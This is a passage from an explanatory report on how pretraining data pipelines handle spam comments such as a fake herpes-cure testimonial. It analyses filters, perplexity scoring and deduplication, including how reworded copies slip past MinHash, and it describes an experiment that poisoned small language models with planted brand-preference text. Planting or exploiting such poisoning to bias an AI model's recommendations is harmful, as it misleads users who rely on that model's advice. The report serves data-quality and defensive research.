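When spam is posted in the comments under an article, these rules can remove it only by accident. Suppose text extraction leaves four lines for each comment: a name, a date, the comment and the word "Reply." Three of the four are short. If the article has 20 long paragraphs, the page passes the short-line rule with 41 comments and fails with 42, whether or not any of them are spam. The duplicate rule is a little more useful because it could remove a page like the Denver library's, which repeats the lottery story, if the copies take up enough of the text, but a single copy would not trigger it.

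Some pipelines also remove contact details. The RefinedWeb pipeline deletes web addresses, and the public release of FineWeb masks email addresses. But a program that searches for email addresses in their usual form would probably miss "tavoquin AT example DOT com," and neither step removes the healer's name.

### Perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a page is. In CCNet, an older pipeline, the model is trained on Wikipedia and estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it. For a text of *N* words, the perplexity is:

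*PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄, …, wᵢ₋₁) )*

If a language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the text's perplexity is 100. Low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual cutoffs keep either the third or the two-thirds of pages with the lowest perplexity.

A list of keywords is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high and the filter removes it. The testimonial uses common words in a natural order, and its one very unusual word, the healer's name, barely raises its perplexity. If the name has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the other 108 words each have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity rises only from 100 to 109. In a page of 1,000 words, it would rise to 101.

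The testimonial would probably still score worse than an encyclopedia article, since Wikipedia has few first-person stories about herpes. But an honest patient's blog would have the same disadvantage, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the testimonial would probably remove the blog too.

### Classifiers trained on good text

The filter behind the DCLM corpus is a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighboring words. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the researchers trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary ones. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and half from highly rated posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary examples were random web pages that had already passed heuristic filters.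 The classifier estimates how likely a page is to belong with the good examples, and the researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

This classifier's training data had no separate label for spam. If 2% of the ordinary examples were spam, then 4,000 spam pages had the same label as 196,000 other pages. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish helpful explanations from ordinary web pages, not fraudulent shops from honest ones. The researchers chose it because it gave the best benchmark scores among the filters they tried. They also tried PageRank, which favors pages that many others link to. It would have been little help against comment spam, since spammers like to post on well-linked sites.

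It is hard to guess how the testimonial would score on its own. The mention of WhatsApp and the sales pitch probably lower its score, but it resembles a Reddit post more than most product pages do because its style is simple and conversational.

Penedo and colleagues used a classifier with a narrower goal to select FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. They had a large Llama model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings from each page's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with a predicted rating of at least 3, which contain 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

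On its own, the testimonial would most likely get a 0 or a 1, because it doesn't teach anything. Pages about business, entertainment and travel also became much rarer in FineWeb-Edu, presumably for the same reason. A false article explaining how a herb destroys the herpes virus might score much higher, because the rating is for educational value and the small model can't check the claim. If the testimonial is a comment below a good article on viruses, the rating mainly reflects the article. Embedding models also have a maximum input length, so a comment near the end of a long page may not affect the rating.

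### How much spam the two classifiers keep

Wettig and colleagues ran both classifiers on their 200-billion-token corpus. For each, they kept the highest-scoring pages, up to 30 billion tokens (15% of the corpus), and measured the share of each page format again.

Spam and advertising pages had 4.4 billion tokens before selection. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept 150 million of these tokens, or about 3%, and they make up 0.5% of the text it chose. The DCLM classifier kept 420 million, or about 10%, and they make up 1.4% of the text it chose. A random selection of the same size would have kept 660 million, or 15%.

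| Format | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Survival, FineWeb-Edu | Survival, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3% | 10% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% | 4% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
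| All text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The shares are from Wettig and colleagues, and the survival rates are calculated from them. Both classifiers remove spam pages more often than other pages, although neither was built to do so, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier is much better at it. The true survival rates could be lower than those in the table because some format labels are wrong. The filters are very likely to keep a good page mislabeled as spam, so such pages make up more of the "spam" after filtering than before. The usual versions of both filters are also stricter, keeping about 9% or 10% of the text rather than the 15% kept in this test.

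A filter can reduce the number of spam pages and still increase the amount of comment spam. The share of comment sections and forums, where a testimonial might be hidden, falls by almost half under the FineWeb-Edu classifier but rises by half under the DCLM classifier, probably because many of the DCLM classifier's examples of good text are Reddit posts. If 1% of the text in comment sections were spam, and the classifier could not distinguish it from other comments, the DCLM selection would contain about 37 million tokens of comment spam, compared with 25 million in a random selection.

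The DCLM classifier may, however, choose the better comment sections. To test how much of each filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues copied that mix but picked pages at random within each topic and format. This reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average benchmark gain but only 35% of the DCLM classifier's, so the DCLM classifier seems to depend more on which pages it picks within a format. Nobody has checked whether the comment sections it picks contain less spam.

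Topic also affects how much spam gets through. Health pages made up 6.5% of the corpus but 14.3% of the FineWeb-Edu selection, and they are the pages where people selling herpes cures would most want to post comments.

### Why one comment rarely sinks a page

All of these classifiers give one score to a whole page. With fastText, it is easy to work out what that means for a comment. The program represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors, and applies a linear formula to the average. This gives the same result as scoring every word separately and then averaging the scores:

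*s = w · ( (1/N) Σ vᵢ ) + b = (1/N) Σ ( w · vᵢ + b )*

Here *vᵢ* is the vector of word *i*, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. Pairs of words have vectors too, but the example below leaves them out.

Take a 900-word article whose words score +2 on average, with a 100-word spam comment whose words score −3. The score for the page is:

*(900 × 2 + 100 × (−3)) / 1,000 = +1.5*

If the cutoff is +1, the page passes and the spam comment enters the corpus with it, though the comment alone would have failed by a wide margin. A second, similar spam comment lowers the page's score to about +1.1, which still passes. A third lowers it to +0.75, and the filter removes the whole page, including the good article.

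The better the article, the more spam a page can contain and still pass the filter. A page whose article scores only +1.2 would fail with a single spam comment, which would lower the page's score to +0.78. Spam is therefore most likely to survive on pages with the best articles, which are the pages developers most want to keep.

Scoring each comment separately would avoid this problem. But a score based on 20 or 50 words is less reliable than one based on 1,000, so the filter would also remove many honest comments. The pipeline would first have to find where each comment begins, which is often unclear after text extraction removes the page's layout.

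### Adding a model trained on spam

Another weakness of most perplexity filters is that they learn only from good text. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Rethinking KenLM*. KenLM is a program for building small word-sequence models, and it is popular for filtering because it doesn't need expensive graphics processors. The researchers trained a "good" KenLM model on 600,000 samples of scientific papers and textbook-style writing, and a "bad" one on a million Twitter posts and 776,142 spam messages.

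Each page gets a perplexity from both models. The two models produce different ranges of values, so the researchers convert each perplexity to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average. They then combine the two:

*score = 0.7 × z(good) − 0.3 × z(bad)*

The filter keeps the pages with the lowest scores. Because of the minus sign, a page that closely resembles the bad text gets a higher score. For example, suppose an honest article about herbs and the Tavoquin testimonial both have a *z*(good) of −0.5, so *z*(good) doesn't distinguish them. If the article's *z*(bad) is +0.5, its combined score is −0.5. If the testimonial's *z*(bad) is −2, its combined score is +0.25, and a cutoff between the two scores would keep the article and remove the testimonial.

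The researchers tested the method on 211 million pages from a 2024 crawl. They kept the best 30% and counted how many of the pages with a high FineWeb-Edu rating (2.5 or more) were among them. A random choice would have kept 30% of these pages. The results were:

| Filter | Highly rated pages kept |
|---|---|
| KenLM trained on Wikipedia | 55% |
| Good model alone | 71% |
| Bad model alone | 34% |
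| fastText trained on the same good and bad text | 75% |
| Good and bad models together | 82% |

Running two models instead of one raised the estimated cost for the whole crawl from $1.42 to $2.50. Either kind of bad text provided most of the benefit. The pair kept 81% of the highly rated pages with only spam messages or only Twitter posts. Adding hate speech to both lowered the result to 79%, perhaps because it is too different from ordinary web pages.

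These numbers measure how many educational pages the filter keeps, so a filter could keep 82% of them and still let through a good deal of spam. The direct evidence about spam is one advertisement for online roulette, which the good model let through and the pair removed. Kim and colleagues explain that advertisements are usually written politely, so a model trained only on good text has trouble detecting them. That reasoning should apply to testimonials too, but the researchers did not test any. Perplexity is also averaged over the page, so a second model does not solve the problem of a short spam comment under a long article.

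### Which harms developers filter for

A filter aimed at fraud would need examples of fraud, and there is little sign that developers have collected them for this purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of pretraining data:

- using only trusted sources;
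- selecting pages by a signal such as upvotes on Reddit;
- comparing pages with good text;
- toxicity classifiers;
- word lists and other rules;
- site blocklists;
- human involvement in choosing or checking data; and
- internal safety policies, often with few details.

For ten systems, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of such filtering at all.

None of the eight approaches is specifically about fraud. But the researchers were studying harm to groups that face discrimination, and they searched the reports for words such as "toxic," "bias" and "hate," not "fraud," "scam" or "spam." They could have missed a fraud filter. The blocklist used for RefinedWeb, for instance, includes phishing sites. The safest conclusion is that published reports mostly cover sexual content and hateful language, with little about fraud.

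Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested whether quality filters remove harmful text, and found that two filters kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. They collected sentences that mention a named person from five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 pages, and flagged harmful ones with word lists and toxicity classifiers. A quality classifier trained to rate Wikipedia highly kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. Another, trained to rate pages linked from Reddit highly, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

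The flagged sentences were toxic rather than fraudulent, so these percentages don't apply to testimonials. But they are a good reason not to assume that a quality filter also works as a safety filter.

### Honest pages that look like spam

Fraudulent testimonials are rare enough that a stricter filter, even an accurate one, would remove mostly legitimate pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a fraudulent testimonial, and a detector catches 90% of these pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million pages, it would remove 900 with fraudulent testimonials and 9,990 without, so about 92% of the removed pages would be legitimate.

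That loss may be acceptable when there is plenty of text, but it wouldn't affect all kinds of sites equally. Lucy and colleagues collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, used them to work out who ran each site, and applied ten existing quality and language filters to another page from the same site. Gopher's rules removed 40% of the pages from a group of online stores and 47% from a group of fashion sites, but 19% from legal sites. Many of the low-scoring shop pages were lists of product names and specifications, which probably appeared next to pictures that a text corpus doesn't include.

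Classifiers trained on good text removed a disproportionate share of local service pages. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, four such classifiers removed 20% to 33% of home inspectors' pages, and two of them also removed about a quarter of real estate agents' pages. These pages resemble spam because they describe a service, praise it and give a phone number.

A fake testimonial has an advantage over these businesses' pages because it looks like a private person wrote it. The filters generally removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organizations' pages. For Gopher's rules, the shares were 25.9% and 28.3%. Gopher's rules also removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages but only 16% of hypnotherapists', most likely because hypnotherapists write in full paragraphs. The rules favor pages that explain things at length, as testimonials do.

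Some spam testimonials contain unusual English, such as "I was diagnosed of," but a filter that treated such mistakes as signs of spam would also remove honest pages by people writing in a second language. Existing filters already tend to give low scores to English pages from Asia. One language checker was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a group about industrial equipment. But the language checkers still gave Asian pages lower scores after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Some of these pages did mix languages, while others were in English and scored low because of the names of people, places and products. The researchers did not know which writers were native speakers, so their results are only indirect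 evidence about second-language writers.

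## Does removing duplicates remove spam?

Deduplication removes spam when the copies are nearly identical and make up most of the page, as with a sales page that appears at thousands of URLs. It works poorly on testimonials whose names change from copy to copy, and it almost never removes a comment posted under two different articles.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

Exact matching is the method that takes the least computation. A program computes a hash of each page, a number that is always the same for the same text, and keeps one page per hash. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model that the Allen Institute trained on Dolma 3, this step alone cut 38.7 billion web pages to 12.8 billion. But changing a single letter changes the hash, so exact matching misses copies of a testimonial in which the healer's name has been changed.

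A second method finds repeated passages within pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all the text of a corpus into one string and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the string in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in this list, so one pass through it finds all the repeats. The researchers removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. These made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4, even though its makers had already removed duplicate paragraphs. One 61-word passage of filler about wedding design occurred 61,036 times.

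Building the array for C4's 350 gigabytes took about 1,000 processor-hours and 1.5 terabytes of storage. That is little compared with what training a model takes, but the whole corpus has to fit in one machine's memory. Developers therefore split larger corpora into shards and search each one separately, so they never compare copies in different shards.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Most pipelines use MinHash to find pages that share much of their wording. It starts from the set of all five-word sequences on each page. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences that occur on both pages divided by the number that occur on at least one.

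Computing *s* for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*, because the smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the pages share that number only if the sequence is on both.

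The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *r* groups of *b* numbers. It treats two pages as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group agree. One group agrees with probability *sᵇ*, so the chance of catching a pair is:

*P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ*

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. These settings catch 56% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The program then puts matching pages into clusters and keeps one page at random from each. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.

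### A testimonial with new names

Suppose a spammer posts a 100-word version of the Tavoquin testimonial on two free blogs and changes six words in the second copy. Each text has 96 five-word sequences. If the six words are well apart, each one alters five sequences, or 30 in all, and the two copies still share 66. Together they have 66 + 30 + 30 = 126 different sequences, so *s* is 66/126, or 0.52. The chance of catching the pair is:

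*1 − (1 − 0.52⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 8%*

Although 94% of the text is the same, MinHash scores the similarity at about half, because one new word changes five of the sequences it compares. If the spammer changes every bold part of the original 109-word testimonial, *s* falls to 0.37 and the chance of a match falls to 0.5%.

Using more hash functions does not help here. RefinedWeb used 9,000, in 450 groups of 20, which separates pairs above and below a similarity of about 0.75 more sharply. Those settings have only a 0.1% chance of catching the six-word change.

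MinHash is more likely to remove a copy when there are thousands of them. If they all change the same six places, a copy joins the main clusters whenever all eight numbers in some group come from the 66 unchanged sequences, since every other copy that meets this condition has the same eight numbers. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − (66/96)⁸)¹⁴, or 51%, so MinHash would remove about half of a large family of copies. If every bold part were changed, it would remove about 10%.

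Detection therefore depends partly on chance when similarity is below the intended threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian corpus, reports a test of two deduplication programs that used FineWeb's grouping. The clusters that only one program found had a median similarity of 0.62, at which the formula gives a 27% chance of a match.

Some pipelines also compare texts by edit distance, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. On this measure, the six-word change leaves a similarity of 0.94, well above the usual cutoff of 0.8. However, this comparison is too slow to run on every pair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that runs it only on pairs MinHash has already flagged, so it can reject false matches but cannot recover missed ones.

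Lee and colleagues found many template pages in C4 that were identical except for the names of places, businesses, products and dates. Their examples at the 0.8 similarity cutoff include two versions of a placeholder notice on a review site. One promises a review by "unwavering" staff, the other by "unshakable" staff. Swapping a few more words would have put the pair below the cutoff.

### The same comment under two articles

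Now suppose the spammer posts the 100-word testimonial unchanged under two different 900-word articles. Each page has 996 five-word sequences, and the two pages share only the 96 from the testimonial. Their similarity is 96/1,896, or about 0.05, and the chance that deduplication matches the two pages is less than one in a billion. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that page-level deduplication did not affect whether the comments they inserted survived.

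Removing repeated passages would catch this case if both pages are in the same shard. The Olmo 3 pipeline used more than 50 shards, so two pages placed at random would be in the same shard less than 2% of the time. If the spammer posted 100 copies and each shard kept one, about 47 would remain. The pipeline also detects only repeats of at least 500 bytes, about 500 characters of English. The full Tavoquin testimonial has 551 characters, so the pipeline would miss a copy with one new word near the middle. A 50-token minimum would still catch that copy, but not one with every bold part changed, because the longest unchanged stretch would then be 23 words.

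Deduplication can also remove a spam comment by accident. If two newspapers carry the same 900-word article with different 100-word comments, the pages have a similarity of 0.82, and FineWeb's settings match them as duplicates about 96% of the time. Which comment survives is then random. The Olmo 3 pipeline instead keeps the most recently crawled page in each cluster. For a page like the Denver library's, that could well be the version that has accumulated the most spam.

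### Matching templates and meaning

Newer methods count passages across the whole corpus. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split pages at line and sentence breaks, replaced numbers with placeholders, and counted how often each passage occurred. Passages that differ only in a phone number or date therefore count as copies. In the samples they inspected, the most frequent passages were mostly page templates, menus, legal notices and advertisements, while passages with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

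Their method therefore keeps more copies of short, rare passages. For a passage with *C* copies and a length of *L* characters, it first keeps *T* copies:

*T = 1 + (C × 0.97ᶜ⁻¹ − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up*

If the data contains two exact copies of the Tavoquin testimonial, *T* is 2 for every sentence and the method keeps both. If it contains 100 copies, *T* is 5, so the method keeps five and removes 95.

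Changing a name can still keep spam in the data, because the method deletes a run of repeated passages only if it is at least 100 characters long. If the spammer changes every bold part, the longest unchanged run of whole sentences is under 90 characters, so the testimonial stays intact. If thousands of copies differ only in the healer's name and contact details, the method deletes the patient's story from nearly all of them but leaves the sentence that praises the healer and the one that tells readers how to reach him.

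Wang and colleagues judged their method by benchmark scores, not by how much spam it removed. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu text processed with their method averaged 52.90 points, compared with 52.79 for suffix arrays and 52.14 for keeping exactly one copy of every passage. The gap between the top two is too small to show that either method is better. MinHash alone scored 51.51, slightly below the 51.89 for the original text.

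Semantic deduplication compares meaning instead of wording. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes the usual steps: compute an embedding for each page, group the embeddings into clusters, and within each cluster drop pages that are closer together than a set distance. This method would probably match two versions of the Tavoquin testimonial on separate blogs. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), neural matching on collections of news and patents produced very large clusters, mostly of texts that followed one template. Hashing produced no clusters of that size.

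A semantic-matching cutoff loose enough to catch every testimonial for a healer could also delete real experiences, since two honest patients' accounts of herpes are close in meaning too. *CuraWeb* (2026), which combines word-based and semantic matching, notes that existing systems usually apply one fixed cutoff, such as a similarity of 0.95, to everything. Semantic matching would also do little to remove spam in comments, since the embedding of a long page mostly reflects the article.

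The table shows what each method would do with two copies of the 100-word testimonial.

| Method | Exact copy on its own page | Six words changed, on its own page | Exact copy under a different article | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Removes one | Keeps both | Keeps both | One hash per page |
| MinHash (FineWeb settings) | Removes one | Removes one 8% of the time | Keeps both | 112 hashes per page |
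| Repeated passages of 50 tokens | Removes one if in the same shard | Keeps both | Removes one if in the same shard | About 1,000 processor-hours for C4 |
| Passage counts (Wang and colleagues) | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both | A count of every passage in the corpus |
| Semantic matching | Removes one | Probably removes one | Probably keeps both | A neural network run on every page |

### One crawl at a time, or all of them

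Penedo and colleagues used FineWeb's 96 crawls, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, to test developers' earlier assumption that more deduplication was always better. In one version, they deduplicated across all crawls, starting with the newest and removing from each older crawl whatever had already appeared. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens overall. In the other, they ran MinHash on each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

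They then trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each version and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. The paper plots these scores as curves, without a table of exact values. The model trained on data deduplicated across all crawls scored only slightly higher than one trained with no deduplication, and far lower than one trained on RefinedWeb. The model trained on data deduplicated separately within each crawl matched the RefinedWeb model.

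To find out why, the researchers looked at one crawl from 2013. Deduplication across crawls had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. They also read samples and found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text. They did not count these, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect on spam but not its size.

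The likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, while much junk appears once and vanishes. Suppose an old crawl has 900 good pages and 100 junk pages, and that 90% of the good pages but only 20% of the junk also appear in newer crawls. Removing those repeated pages from the old crawl leaves 90 good pages and 80 junk pages. Junk has fallen by a fifth, but its share of the crawl has risen from 10% to 47%. Developers usually train on a fixed number of tokens, so a higher share means the model trains on more junk.

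Deduplication may affect comment spam differently, because it keeps or removes the spam along with the page it is on. A library's blog post can appear in dozens of crawls, and deduplicating each crawl separately keeps a copy from each one, including the lottery stories in its comments. This method improved FineWeb's benchmark scores, but it could also leave many copies of the same spam in the data, and models are more likely to memorize repeated text.

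Later results are mixed. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion weights on samples of the DCLM corpus. Training on a random sample gave an average of 44.4 points over 22 tasks, compared with 41.7 when they first deduplicated the whole corpus. But in *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated across all crawls within each of nine test languages, and scores generally rose, though by very different amounts.

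### What the number of copies says about a page

If good pages tend to have many copies, developers could use the count to choose pages. Fang and colleagues kept one copy of each page that had at least seven near-copies, which discarded over 96% of the documents. The resulting model scored 45.8, slightly above the random sample. The best result, 46.1, came from ranking pages by both copy count and a quality classifier's score. Ranking by count alone scored 41.7, but that figure is doubtful because it matches the result for plain deduplication on both published measures, and because ranking by count should have selected roughly the same pages as the seven-copy cutoff.

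*Zyda-2* (2024), however, reports that large clusters of duplicates usually hold low-quality material, such as repeated advertisements and license templates. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues checked what share of pages their quality rules removed at each cluster size. In French and most other languages they examined, the rules removed a larger share than average of pages with no copies and of the most-copied pages, and a smaller share of the pages in between.

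Developers disagree about how much weight to give duplicated pages. According to the FineWeb2 paper, developers of an earlier corpus repeated pages with 2 to 5 copies three times in training and those with over 1,000 copies ten times. FineWeb2 gives the most weight to the duplicate cluster sizes that pass its filters most often, and no extra weight to sizes with below-average pass rates. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to larger clusters but caps the weight of very large ones because their size suggests spam or boilerplate.

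Spam and legitimate text can have the same number of copies. Fifty copies may be one useful page captured in fifty crawls, a news story in fifty newspapers, or an advertisement on fifty blogs. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes recording separately how many crawls and how many domains a page appears in. That would distinguish the page crawled repeatedly from the other two, but not the news story from the advertisement. Spam and legitimate text can also both be unique, as with a freshly reworded testimonial and a personal diary.

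When spam is posted as a comment, the number of copies of the page depends mostly on the article above it. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes duplicates and then repeats the pages that a quality classifier scores highest, up to seven times. If the Tavoquin testimonial is under one of those articles, the pipeline repeats the testimonial along with the article.

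## Can promotional comments reach the training data and sway the model?

Some promotional comments reach the training data, and planted text about as long as a comment can change which of two brands a small base model prefers. Instruction tuning removes most of that preference. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments in Graf and colleagues' July 2026 paper.

### How many comments survive

Graf and colleagues worked with archived pages because posting on live sites could have harmed readers. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They inserted their own comments into pages that already had some, extracted the text, and ran it through three filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline in sequence. The table applies the rates they measured to 100,000 crawled pages.

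| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| First filter | 28.8% | 704 |
| Second filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Third filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Only 5.5% of the comments that survived text extraction passed all three filters. Multiplying the steps gives the share of all crawled pages that could bring an inserted comment into the corpus:

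*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%*

The paper's introduction puts this share at 0.15%. Rounding can't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter much.

The crawl contains 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), so 0.13% is about 2.8 million. If somebody had left a planted comment on every page with comments, that many pages would bring one into the corpus. This figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how much spam is there now.

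A comment already on such a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus. If a spammer leaves the Tavoquin testimonial on 1,000 such pages and it reaches the corpus at the same rate as the inserted comments, about 40 copies will be included.

The 3.4% is probably the least certain number in the calculation. In a wider count, Graf and colleagues searched 100 of the crawl's 100,000 archive files and found comment software on 372,883 pages, of which 84,429 let visitors comment without an account. An average file holds about 21,600 pages, so these counts are roughly 17% and 4% of the pages searched. Even the lower figure may overstate how many pages spammers can post on, because the researchers examined the pages' HTML, which doesn't show whether the site's server blocks spammers. A moderator may also delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

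### One pipeline among several

The survival rates come from a single pipeline, and other developers' choices, such as how they extract text, could change them substantially. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extraction programs and then applied DCLM's filters to each version. Only 39% of the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one.

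The three programs are also designed to extract different kinds of text. The one used for Nemotron-CC, another open corpus, is designed to find full sentences, while FineWeb's is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. Graf and colleagues used Resiliparse, the program used for DCLM. Its documentation, *HTML2Text*, lists an option that determines whether comment sections count as main content. A developer could therefore discard many comments at this step, and the 71.9% depends partly on this setting.

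Large AI companies may also run their own crawlers, which can visit different sites at different intervals. Common Crawl is a reasonable stand-in for open corpora, but it is less clear how well it represents a commercial model's training data.

### Real comments, advertisements and rewritten pages

The inserted comments passed the three filters 5.5% of the time, about three-quarters as often as comments that were already on the pages (7.2%), some of which were presumably spam too. Both rates are low, most likely because the filters score whole pages and remove most pages with comments, whatever the comments say.

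Advertisements from automated ad networks almost never reach a text corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them showed a frame from another site whose contents the crawler could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic links and stray bits of code, with nothing from an advertiser.

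The advertisements for recovery services that the FBI warns about would mostly stay out of the corpus if an ad network supplies them, but the same pitch in a reader's comment could get in. The researchers did not study sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly, both of which can be part of the page's ordinary text.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. A second model then checked whether the planted content was still there. Claims that one brand is better than another remained in 65% of the 300 pages where they had been planted, while strings of random characters remained in only about 1% of pages.

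The researchers did not test testimonials. Marta Quillby's story is fluent prose, like the brand claims, so it would probably survive rewriting fairly often, though a paraphrase that summarizes the story could drop the email address. Rewriting could also make spam harder to recognize later, since it would correct phrases like "I was diagnosed of" that now make some testimonials recognizable.

### Planting a brand preference

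In the second experiment, Graf and colleagues tested how planted text affects a model once it is in the corpus. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that favored one company in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 20 texts for each pair. In one, they asked which carmaker offers better comfort, answered Citroën, and praised its suspension and interiors.

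Each text came in three formats. One labeled the speakers as a user and an assistant, one marked the question and answer with single letters, and one had no labels. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers tested each model by giving it a question and comparing the probabilities it assigned to two answers, one for each brand. The score is how often the model assigned the higher probability to the favored brand's answer.

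The table shows results for the user-and-assistant format. "Clean" is the score of a base model trained without planted text, and the other columns show the gain in percentage points over a clean model of the same size at the same stage of training.

| Weights | Clean base model | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
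| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Without planted text, the largest base model preferred the favored brand 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The lowest planting rate raised this to 63.7%, and the highest, with a hundred times as much planted text, raised it to 71.5%. The lowest rate produced more than half of the total increase, and raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing.

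At the lowest rate, larger models changed more than smaller ones, possibly because developers usually train larger models on more text, so the same percentage amounts to more copies. At the highest rate, all five sizes gained about the same.

The test gives the model only two answers and counts even a slight preference for one of them, whereas a chatbot asked for advice on cars could recommend another brand, such as Toyota. A score of 63.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model would recommend Citroën to 63.7% of users.

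### What remains after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At 1.3 billion weights, the gain fell from 11–19 points to 2–3 points, and it no longer rose steadily with the amount of planted text. With only three brand pairs, a gain that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

Text without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, raised the largest base model's score by 18.2 points at the highest planting rate. After tuning, the gain was gone, and the model scored 0.3 points below its clean counterpart. The smallest model kept 9 points from the same text, so how much the gain fades seems to depend on model size.

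The preference may not be entirely gone from the weights. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as the text planted in its corpus, but they tested the tuned models in their chat format. Part of the drop could come from this change of format, and a question worded more like the planted text might still bring out some of the preference. The small number is the relevant one for ordinary users, since they talk to the model through the chat format.

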